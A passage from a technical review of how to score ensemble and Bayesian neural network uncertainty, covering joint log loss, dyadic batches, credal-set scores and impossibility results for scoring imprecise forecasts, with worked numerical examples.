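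The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which implies that any action's expected reward differs by at most √(d/2) between the two joint predictions. At worst, the user overrates the chosen action by this amount and underrates the best action by the same amount, for a total shortfall of 2√(d/2), or √(2d).

If d is 0.005, the user loses at most 0.1. Once d reaches 0.5, the bound is 1 and guarantees nothing. In the film example, treating the films as independent gives a d of at least 0.693, so the bound exceeds 1, although the actual loss is only about 0.13. A decision can therefore be fairly good even when the joint error is large. An evaluator also can't calculate d for a real network, because that would require exact Bayesian inference. The joint log loss differs from d by the same amount for every method, so an evaluator can use it to rank methods correctly but not to calculate the bound.

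Joint predictions can matter even to someone who needs only one prediction at a time. After one head, the first forecaster should still predict 2/3 for the next toss, while the second should predict 1. A model that stored only the number 2/3 would lack the information to update correctly. Wen and colleagues prove a general version for models that learn from each new label without returning to the old data. If such a model's later predictions have at most ε of extra log loss in total, it must have kept all but ε of the information in its past data about the joint distribution of the future labels. A developer who stores the data and retrains from scratch meets this condition easily, so the theorem matters mainly where retraining is too expensive.

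Joint predictions matter more when the user's own choices determine which outcomes appear. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among K slot machines and sees only the chosen machine's payout. Suppose that K − 1 machines pay out half the time, and the last one either always pays or never does, with equal probability. A player who knows this should try the last machine first, then keep playing it if it pays and abandon it if it doesn't. But the marginal prediction for every machine is 0.5, so a player who knows only those predictions needs on the order of K plays to find the informative machine.

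Wen and colleagues also bound the losses of a player who uses good joint predictions. The bound includes a term of K/√(2τ) per play, where K is the number of machines and τ is the number of rounds the predictions cover. With ten machines, this term falls to 0.1 only when τ reaches 5,000. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why scores on batches of ten predicted success in bandit problems in the experiments.

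### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compared seven methods on artificial problems with known answers. For each problem, a random network with two hidden layers of 50 units assigned probabilities for two labels to points on a plane. The methods learned from between 1 and 1,000 labelled points, at three noise levels. The researchers then measured each method's extra log loss relative to the network that had generated the labels, both on single points and on batches of ten:

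| Method | Error on single points | Joint error on batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

Dropout creates ensemble members by randomly switching off units. Bayes by Backprop learns a distribution for each weight, and a hypermodel learns to turn random numbers into whole sets of weights. Langevin sampling adds noise to training so that the weights are sampled from the posterior, but it took orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

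No method did significantly better than a well-tuned single network on single points, but the last three methods were clearly better on batches of ten. A single network treats the ten labels as independent, so its joint error should be ten times its error on single points, apart from sampling noise. The deep ensemble, dropout and Bayes by Backprop also had joint errors of about that size, so the disagreement among their members barely improved their joint predictions.

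An ensemble with prior functions differs from a deep ensemble mainly in that each member adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trainable one. Training makes the sum fit the data, but the fixed networks keep the members' predictions different away from the data. Prior functions helped mainly when there were few training points, and the benefit grew with the number of inputs scored together.

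This result may overstate the advantage of prior functions. Osband and colleagues drew the fixed networks from the same distribution as the networks that generated the labels, so the method started with a correct description of the problem. They also tuned every method on a score that gave substantial weight to the joint error. However, the ranking on joint error changed little when they generated labels with networks of other widths or activation functions, whereas the ranking on single points sometimes reversed.

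They then used the methods to play bandit problems with 1,000 actions, each described by 50 numbers. At every step, they drew one model from the method's posterior and took the action with the highest predicted reward under that model, a strategy called Thompson sampling. Across six methods (Langevin sampling was too slow to include), the total shortfall in reward over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with the joint error but not significantly with the error on single points. The two methods with low joint errors were also the two with fixed random components, so the correlation largely reflects one difference in design. Thompson sampling also explores only as much as the sampled models' predictions differ, so another strategy might depend less on the quality of the joint prediction.

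### Why random batches hide the difference

Wen and colleagues cite an objection by Chaoqi Wang, Shengyang Sun and Roger Grosse, who found that ordinary log losses almost entirely determine the joint log loss in practice. Kirsch and colleagues explain that this can happen because curated datasets are diverse. One random image's label usually reveals little about another's, so the total correlation of a random batch is close to zero.

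Osband, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, analyse the problem with a large bag of coins, each with its own unknown bias, where all biases are equally likely. Compare three forecasters. The first treats all tosses as independent and fair. The second believes that all the coins share one unknown bias, and the third correctly gives each coin its own. All three give heads a probability of 0.5 on any single toss. Their expected joint log losses over ten tosses depend on which coins the evaluator picks:

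| Batch of ten tosses | Independent tosses | One shared bias | A bias for each coin (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different coins | 6.93 | 7.45 | 6.93 |
| One coin, ten times | 6.93 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| Two coins, five times each | 6.93 | 6.76 | 6.19 |

With ten different coins, the score penalises the second forecaster for linking different coins but gives no credit for correctly linking results from the same coin. With one coin, it gives that credit but doesn't penalise the second forecaster for extending the link to other coins. Only the batch with two coins puts the correct forecaster ahead of both others. If the bag holds 1,000 coins, ten random draws contain a repeat less than 5% of the time, so random batches behave much like the first row.

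Dyadic sampling applies this idea to any dataset. The evaluator picks two random inputs, called anchors, and fills the batch by choosing between them at random. Inputs with many dimensions are like a large bag of coins because two random inputs are rarely close to each other. In a logistic regression with five or more dimensions, dyadic batches of ten inputs were enough for the correct model's error to be half that of a model that always predicted 0.5, while random batches of 10,000 were not.

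Osband and colleagues repeated the testbed experiments with 100-dimensional inputs. On random batches, the joint errors added no information beyond the errors on single inputs. On dyadic batches, the joint errors differed widely between methods, which ranked in much the same order as with two-dimensional inputs. The more dimensions the inputs had, the more training data it took before prior functions stopped helping.

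They then trained the methods on ten real datasets, including tables of wine quality and credit risk and several collections of small images. After tuning, the methods did not differ significantly on single inputs, but they differed greatly on dyadic batches. A method's joint error on the artificial problems correlated with its joint loss on the real data at 0.94, with an interval from 0.86 to 0.99. The relationship also held within each dataset except the small Iris dataset.

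The real datasets have only one label per input, so repeating an image repeats its label instead of drawing a new one. This favours ensembles with confident members. Suppose people are evenly divided about whether an image shows a cat or a dog. On five copies of the image, an ensemble whose members all correctly predict 0.5 has a joint log loss of 3.47, while an ensemble with one member certain of "cat" and one certain of "dog" has a loss of 0.69. Osband and colleagues reply that a simple network classifies these datasets accurately, so few of their labels can be ambiguous. Where labels are noisy, an evaluator should use pairs of different but similar inputs, or collect several labels for each input.

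Osband and colleagues also acknowledge that a model could do well on pairs and badly on large groups. Pairs are enough for a Gaussian process, a model in which the values at any set of inputs follow a joint bell curve, because the means and pairwise covariances determine the whole distribution. For other models, pairs may not be enough.

### Learning from new labels without retraining

Kirsch and colleagues consider dyadic sampling too narrow because it tests a model's ability to learn from only two inputs at a time. Their proposed test, which is closer to practice, reweights a trained model's members by the probability each gave to the labels of some new images. It then measures the ordinary log loss on the rest of the test set and compares it with the loss after retraining on the same labelled images. If the joint predictions were exact, the two losses would agree.

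They tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with 10,000 members created by dropout. The models had trained on a few dozen images and then received five more. The table shows the average change relative to leaving the model alone:

| Five new images | Log loss after reweighting | Accuracy after reweighting | Log loss after retraining | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
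| Chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.0% | −0.075 | +1.8% |
| Chosen to be informative | +0.16 | −5.7% | −0.062 | +2.0% |

Retraining helped with both random and informative images. Reweighting had no effect with random images and did harm with informative ones, although the informative images should have taught the model the most. Surprising labels shift nearly all the weight onto the few members that happened to predict them, and those members may be poor in other respects. Kirsch and colleagues suspect that such simple sampling cannot work for networks with so many parameters, and they think better approximations of the joint prediction are needed. They present the experiment as a first one, and it covers only one dataset and one method. It does show that a method can formally supply joint predictions without being able to learn from them.

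They also propose tests based on active learning with batches of images, in which the evaluator duplicates every image in the pool. A model with poor joint predictions may then fill its batch with copies of one uncertain image, because scores for individual images don't account for how little a second copy's label would add. Earlier work by Kirsch found that choosing batches by their joint predictions performed much better than scoring each image separately.

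### Batches of molecules

Drug developers face the same problem as the film service when they choose which compounds to make and test next. They benefit most from the best compound in the batch, so a batch of near-identical candidates that succeed or fail together is a poor choice. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) choose the batch with the highest expected maximum. To estimate this maximum, they draw many joint predictions for the batch, take the highest value in each, and average those values.

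An epinet is a small network attached to a larger one. It takes a vector of random numbers as an extra input, and each vector produces a different set of predictions, so it can imitate thousands of ensemble members with little computation. In a comparison on artificial functions, epinets with different fixed prior networks had similar ordinary log losses but clearly different joint log losses on dyadic batches. The best version had a prior network pretrained on random curves from a Gaussian process.

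They then simulated a search for compounds that block EGFR, a protein that drug developers target in cancer. The pool held 46,000 compounds, and the search tested 25 in each of 50 rounds. The table shows the mean potency of the ten best compounds found, as a fraction of the maximum on a logarithmic scale:

| Method of choosing | Mean potency of the ten best |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.830 |
| Highest single predictions | 0.869 |
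| Joint predictions, simple prior network | 0.897 |
| Joint predictions, pretrained prior network | 0.913 |

The pretrained version took a fifth of the rounds to match the potency of the best compound the second method found. The versions also ranked in the same order as they did by joint log loss on the artificial functions. But 71% of the compounds were computer-generated, with potencies assigned by a Gaussian process similar to the one used in pretraining, which probably helped the pretrained version.

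The second method also used no measure of uncertainty, so its poor result doesn't prove that the links between compounds mattered. A stricter control would remove only the links by shuffling the draws separately for each compound, as one can shuffle weather samples at each location.

### Data unlike the training data

A method with a good joint score on familiar inputs may score poorly on unfamiliar ones. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) measured joint log loss on eICU, a dataset of intensive-care records, using training patients who were increasingly unrepresentative of the test patients. Ensembles and dropout did well when the training sample was representative but deteriorated sharply as it became more biased.

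Reducing the strength of the prior functions improved the joint log loss on familiar patients but worsened it on unfamiliar ones. Developers usually tune on data that resemble the training set, so they would choose weaker prior functions, which do worse on unfamiliar patients. In another test, Mittal and colleagues trained models on one cluster of patients and then added data from a second. Epinets began with the best joint log loss on the second cluster but improved least after training on data from it. Results also varied with the random seed and with when training stopped. An evaluator who expects unfamiliar inputs should therefore report the joint log loss before and after training the model on some of them, over several seeds.

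### Another meaning of "joint"

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, also argue for a joint distribution, but they mean the distribution of one input together with its label:

p(x, y|D) = p(x|D) p(y|x, D)

The first factor measures how typical the input is of the training data. They argue that a model needs this factor because the spread of an ensemble cannot reliably identify unfamiliar inputs. The entropy of the averaged prediction is at most ln M above a quantity that depends on the highest probability any member gives each label, so M members can express only limited disagreement.

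In their experiment, five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 classified a test set in which 20% of the images showed house numbers instead. The house numbers did not have systematically higher mutual information than the CIFAR-10 images. When the researchers discarded the most uncertain images first, ranking by mutual information gave the worst accuracy on the rest. Ranking by the networks' mean entropy or by the highest class probability did better, and multiplying that probability by the input's true density did better still.

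That last result is an upper limit, because nobody knows the true density in practice. Aldomà and colleagues concede that it is hard to estimate, and cite image models that assigned higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Their evidence supports checking whether an input is familiar before trusting any prediction about it, but it doesn't show that joint log loss over several labels is a better score, because they tested only one input at a time.

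### Too few members

The number of members limits the joint log loss in a similar way. Let s_m be member m's total log loss over a batch, and s_min the smallest of these totals. The joint log loss lies between s_min and s_min + ln M. With five members and 100 inputs, this range is 1.61 wide, or 0.016 per input. On a large batch, the joint log loss per input is therefore very close to the best member's.

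Joint scoring can make a good ensemble look bad. Suppose member A gives the true class 0.9 on half of 100 inputs and 0.3 on the other half, and member B does the reverse. The averaged prediction gives the true class 0.6 every time, for a total log loss of 51.1. Each member alone has a total of 65.5, and so does the joint prediction. The joint formula assumes one member is right throughout the batch, but here the members are useful together because each does well where the other does poorly. An evaluator should report both the averaged and joint totals. If the averaged predictions score better on natural batches, the members complement one another and do not represent rival hypotheses well.

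When the members are draws from a Bayesian posterior, using only a few draws also makes the score unreliable. If the second coin forecaster represents the belief with five random draws, there is a 13% chance that none of them is the tails-only coin. A single tail would then make the loss infinite, even though tails had a positive probability under the belief. With 20 draws, the chance of missing the tails-only coin is 0.03%. Osband and colleagues used 1,000 draws per method on the testbed, and the later logistic regression experiments used 10,000. Wang-Henderson and colleagues found that the number of draws needed for a stable estimate of the expected maximum grew with the square of the batch size, and that their search became less efficient as they cut the draws from 5,000 to 10. Adding draws to a deep ensemble of five requires further training, so its joint score should be compared with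 the scores of other methods limited to five draws.

### Products that underflow

Multiplying many probabilities can produce a number too small for the computer to store. If a member gives each of 120 labels a probability of 0.4, the product is about 10⁻⁴⁸, which a standard 32-bit number rounds to zero. If this happens to every member, the software reports an infinite loss. The remedy is to add log losses instead of multiplying probabilities:

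joint log loss = s_min + ln M − ln Σ_m exp(s_min − s_m)

The largest term in the sum is now exactly 1, and any term that rounds to zero was too small to affect the result. For example, two members with totals of 110 and 114 have a joint log loss of about 110.7.

### The choice of batches

The same predictions and labels can produce very different joint scores depending on how the evaluator groups the inputs. Suppose an ensemble has two members and is tested on four photographs, two of a cat and two of a dog. One member gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for every photograph, and the other gives it 0.1. The total joint log loss is 1.78 if the evaluator pairs photographs of the same animal, and 4.82 if the evaluator pairs each cat with a dog. The total for the averaged predictions is 2.77 with either pairing. Two evaluators could therefore calculate the joint loss correctly and reach opposite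 conclusions about whether the members' disagreement is valuable or harmful.

The evaluator should therefore fix the batches before seeing any scores and use the same ones for every method. Joint losses from studies with different batch sizes or sampling schemes are not comparable. Ideally, the batches should match how the predictions will be used, for example by grouping patients who share a ward's ventilators or compounds that compete for places in one round of tests. Dyadic batches suit a general comparison of methods, but they contain far more repetition than most users will encounter, so a large gain on them may correspond to a small one in practice. Reporting scores on random batches as well would show how much of the gain remains.

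## Scoring a set of probability vectors against its average

Joint log loss needs several inputs to detect what averaging discards. Manchingal and colleagues designed a score that needs only one labelled input and accepts both averaged and unaveraged predictions. It treats every prediction as a credal set, which contains a single probability vector when the prediction is an average. The score is the sum of two penalties, one for the set's distance from the true label and one for the set's size. The user chooses the weight λ on the size penalty, which largely determines whether the set or its average scores better.

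### From members to a credal set

Suppose that three members assign these probabilities to the classes a, b and c:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Member 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Member 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Averaged prediction | 0.433 | 0.367 | 0.2 |

The evaluator first finds the lower probability of every group of classes, meaning the smallest probability that any member gives that group. The members give "a or b" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, so its lower probability is 0.6.

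The next step converts lower probabilities, written P(A), into masses. The mass of a group is the part of its lower probability that its smaller subgroups do not already account for. The formula, known as the Möbius inverse, is

m(A) = Σ (−1)^(|A| − |B|) P(B)

where the sum runs over all subgroups B of A, including A itself, and |A| is the number of classes in A. For "a or b", the mass is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1.

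| Group of classes | Lower probability | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| b | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| a or b | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| a or c | 0.4 | 0 |
| b or c | 0.3 | 0 |
| a, b or c | 1 | 0.3 |

The masses add up to 1. The members differ in how they divide the 0.3 of probability in the last row among the three classes.

The masses then give the vertices, or corners, of the credal set. To find each one, the evaluator puts the classes in some order and gives each class in turn the mass of every remaining group that contains it. With the order a, b, c, class a receives 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7, b receives 0.2 and c receives 0.1, which is member 1's prediction. The six possible orders produce four different vertices: the three members' predictions and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which no mixture of the members can produce. The credal set is therefore slightly larger than the set of all mixtures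 of the members, as Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge.

Some combinations of member predictions produce negative masses. If three members predict (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), each pair of classes has a mass of 0.5 and the set of all three classes has a mass of −0.5. Manchingal and colleagues set negative masses to zero. The remaining masses add to 1.5, so the software has to rescale them. After rescaling, one vertex gives the first class a probability of 2/3, although no member gave it more than 0.5. An evaluator who uses the method should check how often negative masses occur.

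Ten classes form 1,023 groups, and a hundred classes form far too many to list, so for large problems Manchingal and colleagues use clustering to select a fixed number of relevant groups. They also calculate only two vertices per class, one with the class first in the order and one with it last. In theory, using fewer vertices should not change the score, because the true class already gets its highest probability when it is placed first, and the size penalty depends only on the masses. But in their check on four classes of CIFAR-10, the mean size penalty for a Bayesian network's correct predictions was 0.564 with two vertices per class and 0.033 with all the vertices, so the two calculations must have differed in some other way.

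### Distance plus size

The measure of size is non-specificity:

NS = Σ m(A) ln |A|

A group with one class contributes nothing, because ln 1 = 0. In the example, NS is 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.3 × ln 3 = 0.399. NS is zero for a single probability vector. Its maximum is the logarithm of the number of classes, here ln 3 = 1.099, which it reaches when the set contains every possible distribution.

Manchingal and colleagues measure the distance as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the label to the closest vertex. When the label is a single class, this is minus the logarithm of the highest probability that the set allows for that class. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) explains that a set made of all the mixtures of its members reaches its highest and lowest probabilities at the members themselves, because the probability of a class changes linearly from one distribution to another.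 The larger set built from lower probabilities has the same upper limit for each class, unless negative masses or omitted groups have distorted it. The distance is therefore the log loss of the member that gave the true class the highest probability.

The full score, for which lower is better, is

E = KL + λ × NS

For an averaged prediction, NS is zero and E is the ordinary log loss. With λ = 1, the three-class example gives:

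| True class | Distance of the set | E for the set | E for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.357 | 0.756 | 0.836 |
| b | 0.511 | 0.910 | 1.003 |
| c | 0.916 | 1.315 | 1.609 |

In this example, the label doesn't affect whether the set or its average scores better. The set scores better here, and the average would score better if λ were 2.

Manchingal and colleagues considered measuring the distance from the centre of the set instead, but rejected this because a single prediction at the centre would have the same distance and no size penalty, so it would always score better than the set. Measuring from the farthest vertex would score the ensemble by its worst member. Measuring from the closest vertex gives sets an advantage that the size penalty can offset, but the construction doesn't guarantee that the two balance.

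Non-specificity is only one of several ways to measure the size of a credal set. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out that a credal set has no unique single-number measure of uncertainty. One alternative is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set, and another compares the upper and lower expected values of chosen functions.

### Results on three image datasets

In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Manchingal and colleagues trained eight kinds of model, all with the same 50-layer architecture. A deep ensemble of 15 networks and a Bayesian network, from which they drew 100 predictions per image, allow a direct comparison of a set with its average. They also took 100 draws from an evidential network, which outputs a second-order distribution directly. The other five were an ordinary network, a single network that detects unfamiliar inputs separately,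 and three models designed to output credal sets or masses.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Distance of the set | NS | E for the set, λ = 1 | E for the average | Break-even λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, deep ensemble | 99.3% | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0.27 |
| MNIST, Bayesian network | 99.6% | 0.002 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 93.8% | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.415 | 0.195 | 0.43 |
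| CIFAR-10, Bayesian network | 89.2% | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.409 | 0.420 | 1.07 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 74.1% | 0.019 | 3.182 | 3.201 | 1.062 | 0.33 |
| CIFAR-100, Bayesian network | 71.3% | 0.146 | 2.348 | 2.494 | 1.617 | 0.63 |

Manchingal and colleagues do not report the last column, but it follows from their averages. The set has the lower score when λ is below

(log loss of the average − distance of the set) / NS

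and the average has the lower score when λ is above it. For the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10, this is (0.195 − 0.031)/0.385, or about 0.43.

At λ = 1, the average scores better than the set in five of the six comparisons. The exception is the Bayesian network on CIFAR-10, where the set is ahead by only 0.011. Individual image scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4 for the set and 1.5 for the average, so with 10,000 test images the standard error of the difference would be about 0.02 if the two scores for each image were treated as independent. Pairing the scores image by image could show whether the difference is real.

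At λ = 1, the average scored better than the set on the CIFAR-10 images that the deep ensemble classified correctly (0.050 against 0.306), but worse on the images it got wrong (2.378 against 2.055). The break-even λ is about 0.16 for the correct predictions and 1.21 for the errors. The average scores better overall mainly because 94% of the predictions were correct. On a test set with more errors, the same ensemble's set could score better than its average at the same λ.

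The main rankings leave out every model that gives a single probability vector, so they do not show any of this. Among the remaining models on CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble's set ranks first for λ from 0.1 to 0.9. At λ = 1, a network that assigns masses to groups of classes ranks first, with 0.407. In an appendix that includes the single predictions, the averaged deep ensemble ranks first from λ = 0.5 upwards.

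The ranking also depends on the measures of distance and size. With the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded, symmetric variant of KL, the deep ensemble's set scores worse than its average once λ reaches 0.3. Manchingal and colleagues note that this divergence has a much smaller range than KL and suggest dividing λ by 25 to compensate. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only together with the distance used.

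When non-specificity was replaced with the difference between the highest and lowest entropy, the averaged deep ensemble came first at every λ tried, even 0.1. This result needs checking because the published scores imply a mean entropy difference of about 3.3 bits for the network that assigns masses to groups of classes, close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32. That network's mean non-specificity is only 0.009, so its credal sets are almost single points and the entropy difference should be close to zero.

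### Winning by including everything

The distance term has the same weakness as best-of-N error for predicted paths because it depends only on the most favourable member. In the earlier example where members gave the true class 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the distance is 0.105, which is the best member's loss, while the averaged prediction has a loss of 0.629. Adding a member can lower the distance but never raise it. Ten members that each predicted a different class with certainty, whatever the image, would have a distance of zero on every image in CIFAR-10.

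The evidential network came close to this. It had the lowest accuracy of the eight models on CIFAR-10, 59%, but the smallest distance, 0.002. Its non-specificity was 2.267 out of a possible 2.303, so its credal sets contained nearly every distribution. At λ = 1, the size penalty puts it last, with a score of 2.270. At λ = 0.1, it scores 0.229, better than the 0.309 of the single network that detects unfamiliar inputs, which classifies 91% of the images correctly.

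A useful baseline is the vacuous set, which contains every distribution and requires no model. Its distance is always zero, so with K classes its score is λ ln K. On CIFAR-10 at λ = 0.1, it scores 0.230, almost the same as the evidential network. On CIFAR-100, it scores better than the averaged deep ensemble whenever λ is below 0.23, even though the ensemble classifies 74% of images correctly. A user who considers a 74% accurate classifier better than none should therefore not use a λ that low on this dataset. The deep ensemble's own set scores worse than its average once λ exceeds 0.33, so the set's advantage is meaningful only in the narrow range between 0.23 and 0.33.

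The size penalty limits the benefit of adding members, but it also makes the score depend on the number of members. Manchingal and colleagues found that E rose as they increased the deep ensemble from 5 to 30 networks and the Bayesian network from 50 to 500 draws, because the sets grew and the distance did not fall enough to compensate. An averaged prediction usually improves with more members, so a developer could change the result of the comparison by changing the ensemble's size. The evaluator should fix the number of members in advance and, if possible, repeat the comparison with several different numbers of members.

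The size penalty also doesn't test whether disagreement is useful. E adds λ × NS to every image's score, whether the prediction is right or wrong, although Manchingal and colleagues write that an ideal model should have high non-specificity on the images it gets wrong. Imprecision on an error therefore improves the score only if it brings the set close enough to the true label to outweigh the added penalty.

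### Leaving λ to the user

Manchingal and colleagues see the choice of λ as a strength because users differ in how much imprecision they can tolerate. They suggest choosing λ based on whether the system may abstain, whether precision or accuracy matters more, and the consequences of errors and abstentions. For example, they recommend a low λ for a system that identifies crop diseases from drone images, because it can send ambiguous images to a person. They recommend a high λ for a self-driving car that has to decide at once whether a dark patch on the road is a shadow or an obstacle, because it cannot abstain.

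They illustrate this with four models whose figures match models from the CIFAR-10 experiment. The deep ensemble's set has the best score at λ = 0.1 and 0.5, and the network that assigns masses to groups has the best at λ = 2, with 0.416. The averaged deep ensemble is not among the four, but its score, 0.195 at any λ, would have beaten all of them at 0.5 and 2, so the method would select the average for the car. This agrees with the earlier result that the average is enough for choosing one action about one outcome.

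The crop example is less convincing. Whether to send an image to a person depends on the cost of human review, the loss from a wrong diagnosis and how the system decides which images to send. E includes none of these. Two users who both allow abstention might need quite different values of λ, and the three questions do not determine which value to use.

In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) say they know of no operational method for finding a user's preferred trade-off. They propose one for classifiers that answer with a set of classes, such as "cat or dog". A correct single class scores 1, a pair that includes the correct class scores (θ + 1)/4, and a wrong answer scores 0, where θ is a number between 1 and 3 that describes the user.

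The procedure finds θ by asking the user to compare classifiers. Suppose one classifier always names a single class and is right in 80% of cases. Another gives a correct single class in 65% of cases and a correct pair in 20%. If θ is 2, a correct pair is worth 0.75 and both classifiers score 0.80. A user who prefers the second classifier must have a θ above 2, so one answer eliminates half the range. After five answers, the range is about 0.06 wide. In tests on standard tabular and image datasets, the procedure converged on the target value after presenting a few cases.

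Researchers could try the same approach for λ, but while most people can choose between receiving "cat" and "cat or dog", few could say whether they prefer the vector (0.433, 0.367, 0.2) or a region with four corners. Until someone has measured a user's λ, an evaluator should report the distance, the non-specificity and the break-even value separately, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on λ.

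### Why no fixed score rewards honest imprecision

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, showed that no real-valued score for imprecise forecasts is strictly proper. Such a score would remove the need to choose λ by taste, since forecasters would do best by reporting exactly as much imprecision as they had.

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, define what it means for a score to reward honesty when a forecaster's belief is a set of distributions. The honest report must have an expected score at least as good as any other report's under every distribution in the set, and strictly better under at least one. They prove that no score meets this requirement. Even without the strict part, the only scores that qualify are those that give every forecast the same result.

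A yes-or-no outcome shows where the conflict arises. Suppose we score forecasts of a single probability with log loss. A forecaster who reports certainty of "yes" has a loss of zero if the outcome is yes. Another forecaster has no idea and honestly reports the whole range from 0 to 1. That range includes certainty of "yes", so the honest report must do at least as well as a confident "yes" when the outcome is yes, which requires a loss of zero or less. The same reasoning applies when the outcome is no. But then a third forecaster, who knows that the probability is exactly 0.5, does best by pretending to have no idea, because reporting the whole range has an expected loss of at most zero and reporting 0.5 has an expected loss of 0.693.

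The score E gives a number for each set and outcome, so the theorem applies to it. With λ = 1, a forecaster who knows that the probability is 0.5 can improve the expected score from 0.693 to 0.633 by reporting an interval from 0.28 to 0.72 instead. For two classes, exaggerating imprecision improves the expected score whenever λ is below 1/ln 2, or about 1.44. Above that value, a single probability has the best expected score, whatever the true probability is. With ten classes, some exaggeration improves the expected score at any λ below about 3.9, provided every class is possible. Manchingal and colleagues used only values of λ below this threshold.

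Neural networks have no intention to deceive anyone, but developers tune them to improve their scores. A user who selects the model with the lowest E will favour models with too much imprecision if λ is low and too little if λ is high. Manchingal and colleagues also plan to study E as a training loss, which would push the network directly towards the degree of imprecision that λ rewards.

In *Scoring imprecise credences*, the philosophers Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use a slightly generalised version of the theorem to argue that two of Jim Joyce's claims are incompatible. Joyce had argued that degrees of belief are rational because of their accuracy, and that a set of probability functions represents them better than a single one.

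The theorem does not prevent an evaluator from discovering a forecaster's set by other means. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*, keep an ordinary strictly proper score for single probabilities and ask which forecasts the forecaster would consider acceptable under it. The answer depends on how the forecaster makes decisions. Suppose the forecaster thinks that the probability of rain is either 0.6 or 0.8:

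| The forecaster accepts a forecast if ... | Acceptable forecasts |
|---|---|
| it is the best one under some probability in the set | 0.6 and 0.8 |
| no other forecast is better under every probability in the set | everything from 0.6 to 0.8 |
| it has the best worst-case expected score | 0.6 only, with the Brier score |

The first rule reveals the set exactly, the second adds the values in the gap, and the third reduces the set to one number. The first two results hold for every strictly proper score, but the third depends on the score. With the Brier score, the number is the point in the range closest to 0.5. Schervish and colleagues give another strictly proper score for which it is the point closest to 0.577. Applied to an ensemble, the first rule would return the members' predictions, which the evaluator already has. It does not show whether those predictions are better than their average.

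### A score that involves the decision-maker

Singh and colleagues trace the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision. One report may be better than another under some of the distributions in the forecaster's set and worse under others, and the set provides no way to choose between the two. They propose that the person who will use the forecast should supply an aggregation rule, which combines the expected payoffs under the different distributions, such as by taking their mean or minimum.

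The forecaster then receives a fixed fee plus a share of the user's payoff. If the forecaster knows the user's aggregation rule, no other report is better than the honest one, but a report that conceals the set may be equally good. For example, suppose the user averages the distributions and the forecaster believes that either (1, 0) or (0, 1) is right. Reporting both leads to the same action and payment as reporting (0.5, 0.5), so the forecaster has no reason to reveal the disagreement. Singh and colleagues prove that this problem arises for every aggregation rule that ranks one action above another whenever the first has a higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set.

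The proposed solution is to keep the exact rule from the forecaster until the forecast is made. The user announces a probability distribution over possible rules, receives the forecast, and then draws the rule at random. Each rule is a set of weights on the extreme points of the reported set.

For example, suppose the user chooses a number x between 0 and 1 and loses (x − y)², where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not. The forecaster believes that the probability of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The user acts on a weighted average of the two ends of the reported range, with a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the forecaster reports only the midpoint, 0.4, the user chooses 0.4 whatever the draw. But if the draw puts nearly all the weight on the lower end, the forecaster would consider 0.2 a better choice. Reporting the midpoint adds 0.013 to the forecaster's expected loss, averaged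 over the draws, so reporting the honest range is strictly better.

This requires a lot of the user, who must know the payoff of every action, and those payoffs must determine a unique best action for each probability. A doctor who can only treat or not treat fails this condition, because the two actions are equally good at the threshold and many different probabilities lead to the same choice. Setting a quantity, as in the rain example, meets it. The user must also give every possible set of weights a chance of being drawn, announce those chances in advance, and act on the weights drawn, even if they are extreme. The forecaster must judge each report using the same weights as the user.

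Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work, where scoring against recorded labels would be a problem. In the rain example, the user's expected loss is 0.013 higher with the honest range than with the midpoint, whether or not it rains, because squared error penalises the variation in x. If an evaluator applied this score to the two extreme members of an ensemble, their average would therefore have a lower expected loss on every input. The honest range is better only by the forecaster's own calculation, which changes with the weights drawn, while the recorded outcomes stay the same.

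## Checking whether disagreement among members can be trusted

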